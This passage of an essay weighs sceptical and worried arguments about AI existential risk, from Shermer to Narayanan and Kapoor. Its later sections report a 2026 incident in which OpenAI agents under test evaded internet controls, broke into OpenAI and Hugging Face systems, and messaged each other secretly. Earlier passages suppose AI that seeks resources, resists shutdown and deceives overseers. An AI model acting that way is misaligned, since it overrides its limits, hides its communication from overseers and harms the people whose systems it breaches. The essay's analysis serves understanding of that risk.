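2. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system is likely to seek both.
3. A system that can improve its own design might become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
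4. People who then noticed that it was doing the wrong thing might be unable to stop it.

Writers on AI call this an existential risk, by which they mostly mean a risk of human extinction.

### A perfect record of failed prophecies

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, rejected the argument in a 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. One of his reasons was the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". For predictions of human extinction, we could hardly observe any other rate, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Thomas would reply that our survival is still evidence that past dangers were not too great. But many of the failed prophecies were about divine judgement, so their failure is weak evidence about machines.

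An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), which carries essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why a run of failed warnings can mislead. In its example, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it anyway and is fine. If he keeps raising the dose and she keeps warning him, she may be wrong many times before the drug harms him.

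Suppose the deadly dose is equally likely to be 100 mg, 200 mg, and so on up to 1,000 mg. The first dose has a 1 in 10 chance of killing him. After nine harmless doses, the tenth is certain to kill him. Laplace's rule would put the chance at 1 in 11, because it treats every dose as the same trial. AI development is like the rising doses, because developers try to make each new model more capable than the last.

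Shermer had better arguments. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to shut it down. If each has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. That makes disaster unlikely, but 3% is far above the break-even probability for many precautions. Shermer did not recommend doing nothing, but he thought AI was developing slowly enough to leave plenty of time for building fail-safe systems. That judgement looks much less plausible now.

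He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. Schmidt was assuming that the detection probability was high and that people would notice early enough to act. Swoboda and colleagues mention that by 2023 Schmidt himself had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

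### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a more careful argument from missing evidence. He was answering two works of that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both rely on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, that a machine able to redesign itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi's argument goes like this:

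1. The catastrophe requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and ours) that nobody can correct.
2. In the sixty years since Good wrote, nobody has observed any of the three.
3. So people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

He calls the last step a Bayesian update and rejects the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He is right that a lack of evidence can count against a catastrophe. How much it counts depends on his unstated premise that, if a catastrophe were coming, at least one of the three would probably have appeared by November 2025.

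Suppose the initial probability of catastrophe is 10%. If there was a 90% chance that a coming catastrophe would already have shown signs, seeing none lowers the probability to about 1%. If that chance was only 5%, the probability falls to about 9.5%. The sixty years are weak evidence against catastrophe, because for most of that time computers were too limited for anyone to expect any of the three. *AI 2027* put the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, so an uneventful 2025 would not have surprised its supporters. Nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by November 1942 either, and Fermi's group achieved one the next month.

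El Louadi supports his second premise with two charts. The first shows the error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula that relates computing power to error. The chart therefore had almost no chance of detecting the self-improvement he was looking for, because a system that had begun to improve itself would have bent the line only if it also changed how much computing power developers used.

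In the second chart, yearly research spending rises from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, falls from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi sees diminishing returns, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

Even a smooth trend can cross an important threshold. For example, a chain reaction in uranium starts to grow when the average number of further fissions that each fission causes rises gradually from 0.9 to 1.1.

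El Louadi's best evidence is that, by his account, human researchers conceived every major advance of 2023–2025. That would probably not be so if AI systems had already been redesigning themselves. It is a good reason to think that no intelligence explosion had begun by late 2025, but a much weaker reason to think that none will. He concedes that his data do not rule out a later acceleration. He still concludes that scholars should give a near-term catastrophe a low probability and that governments should concentrate on job losses, bias and the power of a few large companies.

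### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people who want to set the risk aside should have to prove their case. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He hoped the title would become a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is not a neutral party.

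He was responding to a 2023 editorial in Nature, in which the editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called such talk fearmongering, compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, and suspected that it helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation.

Price objected that the editors could not have had the expertise to reject warnings from leading researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, with the certainty needed when the stakes are so high. He did not claim that disaster was likely. He borrowed a comparison from Heather Douglas between emergency rooms and criminal courts, which both put the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients in order to miss as few real ones as possible, and a criminal court lets some guilty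 people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

He proposed commercial aviation as a very crude guide to how safe AI should be. There is about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treated that as an upper limit on the acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths, which Kent would have thought far too many. It is also unclear whether a flight corresponds to the release of one model, a year of development, or the whole history of AI.

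Price considered two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI disaster. He replied that estimates of risk are often imprecise and disputed, and that people have to decide anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough threat could justify prohibiting almost anything. He answered that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only if those claims deserve some trust.

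His slogan also leaves out the cost of the precaution, which affects the break-even probability as much as the size of the loss does. If $1 billion of safety research and a $1 trillion pause in development would prevent the same disaster, the research breaks even at a probability a thousand times lower. Price was asking the editors of Nature only to take a warning seriously, which would have required very little effort.

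### Distractions and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues examined the editorial's complaint, which they call the Distraction Argument. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. They found little evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT explains the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, better than fear of extinction does. The governor of California signed several laws against deepfakes while vetoing a bill about catastrophic risks.

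These examples are a small sample, and attention is hard to measure. But even if the Distraction Argument were correct about attention, it could not justify dismissing the risk. A warning can distract people from important matters and still be true, as when a fire alarm interrupts a meeting because there is a fire.

Another popular argument, similar to Schmidt's, is that before AI could kill everyone, people would have to build a superintelligent system, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. On this view, people could intervene at any of these steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one".

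Swoboda and colleagues agree that decisions made before anyone builds such a system matter a great deal. They doubt that the later checkpoints would help, because a superintelligence could deceive people, influence public opinion and make money on financial markets. This reply is almost true by definition, since they define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. It applies less to weaker systems, which people might well be able to switch off.

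The checkpoints are real opportunities to stop, but people who have already decided that there is no danger have no reason to use them.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He points out in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody had much idea of what would follow when the printing press arrived or the age of fossil fuels began. He recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as rather unlikely. He also warns that destruction is easier to imagine than a working society, so people who reason about the distant future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism.

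Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that we have no idea how things will go, and that they will therefore be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. This would be as uncertain as anything could be, but nobody would conclude that it was safe. Unsure what Cowen's argument was, he tried three versions of it:

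- **Disasters of this kind are rare.** No major invention has wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't. Alexander answers that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which he puts at about a dozen. Scientists would dispute that count, because some of those species lived alongside each other for a long time, but his point is that someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
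- **Extinction is one possibility among many.** If there are a hundred possible outcomes, each might seem to have a 1% chance. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more outcomes, and there is no reason to think them equally likely.
- **Nobody has proved that it will happen.** Alexander recalls experts who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

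The third version is the pooh-pooh argument with nothing added. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He also claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, whereas Peirce would have refused to give any number. Alexander's rule repeats the mistake in the second version, because it divides the possibilities into two and assumes they are equally likely.

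Alexander's reply is not quite fair to Cowen, who never says that everything will be fine. Cowen expects great upheavals, supports research on making AI safe, and has helped to pay for some of it. His main reason for going ahead with AI is that there is no safe status quo to preserve. He thinks the world was about to become less stable anyway, and that AI might help with other existential risks. In the interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he said that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state.

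So Cowen's argument is about alternatives, similar to Hansson's test of whether not building the bridge is just as dangerous. It would succeed if the unknown dangers with and without advanced AI were about equal. Hansson's features suggest they are not, since a machine more intelligent than people would be new and its effects might have no limit in space or time. But Cowen could reply that a world where rival governments build such a machine first has the same features.

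### Numbers without a method

Alexander wants everyone to name a probability, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify one.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a large one should occur, but there is no such theory for AI. Estimates for AI therefore rest on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged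 from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' median was 3%, compared with 0.38% for people with a strong record in forecasting other events.

A good forecasting record does not show who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%, so she may overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

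They suspect the estimates are too high. People who choose to work on AI tend to believe it will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This also weakens Price's appeal to experts, because experts might have given some of the warnings whether or not the danger was real.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not make the pooh-pooh argument, because they do not conclude that the catastrophe will never happen, and they acknowledge that concrete evidence may come too late. Like Peirce, they deny that ignorance yields a definite probability. That objection applies equally to anyone who says the chance is one in a million.

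Narayanan and Kapoor still place the burden of proof on one side, but on the opposite side from Price. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom for the sake of a guess, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. This is compatible with Price's main claim, because it may be that nobody can show either that the risk is negligible, as Price requires for dismissing it, or that it is 10%, as a ban might require. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk. That is also a claim about the likelihood of an unprecedented event, so it needs as much support as the numbers they reject.

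### The break-in at Hugging Face

Under Peirce's rule, the pooh-pooh argument arguably stopped applying to AI long before 2026, because a worked-out mechanism for catastrophe counts as positive evidence. Sceptics could still reply that the mechanism was only theoretical.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

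FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that the agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) secretly communicated with each other through message boards. Before breaking out, one of them wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it, and OpenAI employees later revealed that the company's agents were responsible. Schmidt was right that humans would notice, but at first the victims did not know which computers to turn off.

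### What the incident is evidence for

The break-in shows that AI agents can act outside their instructions and get past the barriers around them. It is also a small example of the second step in the argument for AI catastrophe, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. El Louadi's claim that nobody had observed autonomous strategic behaviour is harder to defend now than it was in November 2025.

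The incident is not an example of AI escaping human control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path to catastrophe. In a simplified version, their path has six stages:

1. AI starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
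4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Humanity dies out or can never recover.

The break-in reached the second stage. Suppose a sceptic had given each of the six stages a 1 in 10 chance of happening if the earlier ones did, and so gave the whole path a one in a million chance. If the break-in convinces her that the first two stages will happen, her estimate for the whole path rises to 1 in 10,000. Someone who had already given each of those two stages a 90% chance would raise their own estimate by only about a quarter. Both can be reasoning correctly, though the incident should make the sceptic wonder whether her other four guesses were also too low.

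FAI's title uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident", meaning one that we should expect from a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another. Anyone who sees the break-in as a normal accident will find it less surprising and treat it as weaker evidence of something worse to come. But normal accidents can be disasters, and calling one normal does not show that the next will be small.

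More incidents may not bring the two sides together, because they mostly disagree about causes and predictions rather than facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI up to March 2026. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. Claims of fact made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements. Two-thirds of the disagreements were about what causes what or what will happen. These results come from a single podcast and depend on sorting by AI models, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

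In one of the pairs, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that every technological breakthrough leads to countermeasures, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replies that existential risks allow no second chance. An optimist can treat the break-in as another example of LeCun's point, since people found the culprits and could improve their defences, while a pessimist can say that people recovered because these agents were not capable enough to prevent it. Every incident that people survive fits both views, and an incident that only the pessimist's view could explain might leave nobody able to learn from it.

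The details of an incident can be more informative than the fact that people survived it. For example, an incident shows that a safeguard works only if the safeguard stopped the agents from going further, not if they never tried. In July 2026, before OpenAI published its account of the incident, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked the company for far more information "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).
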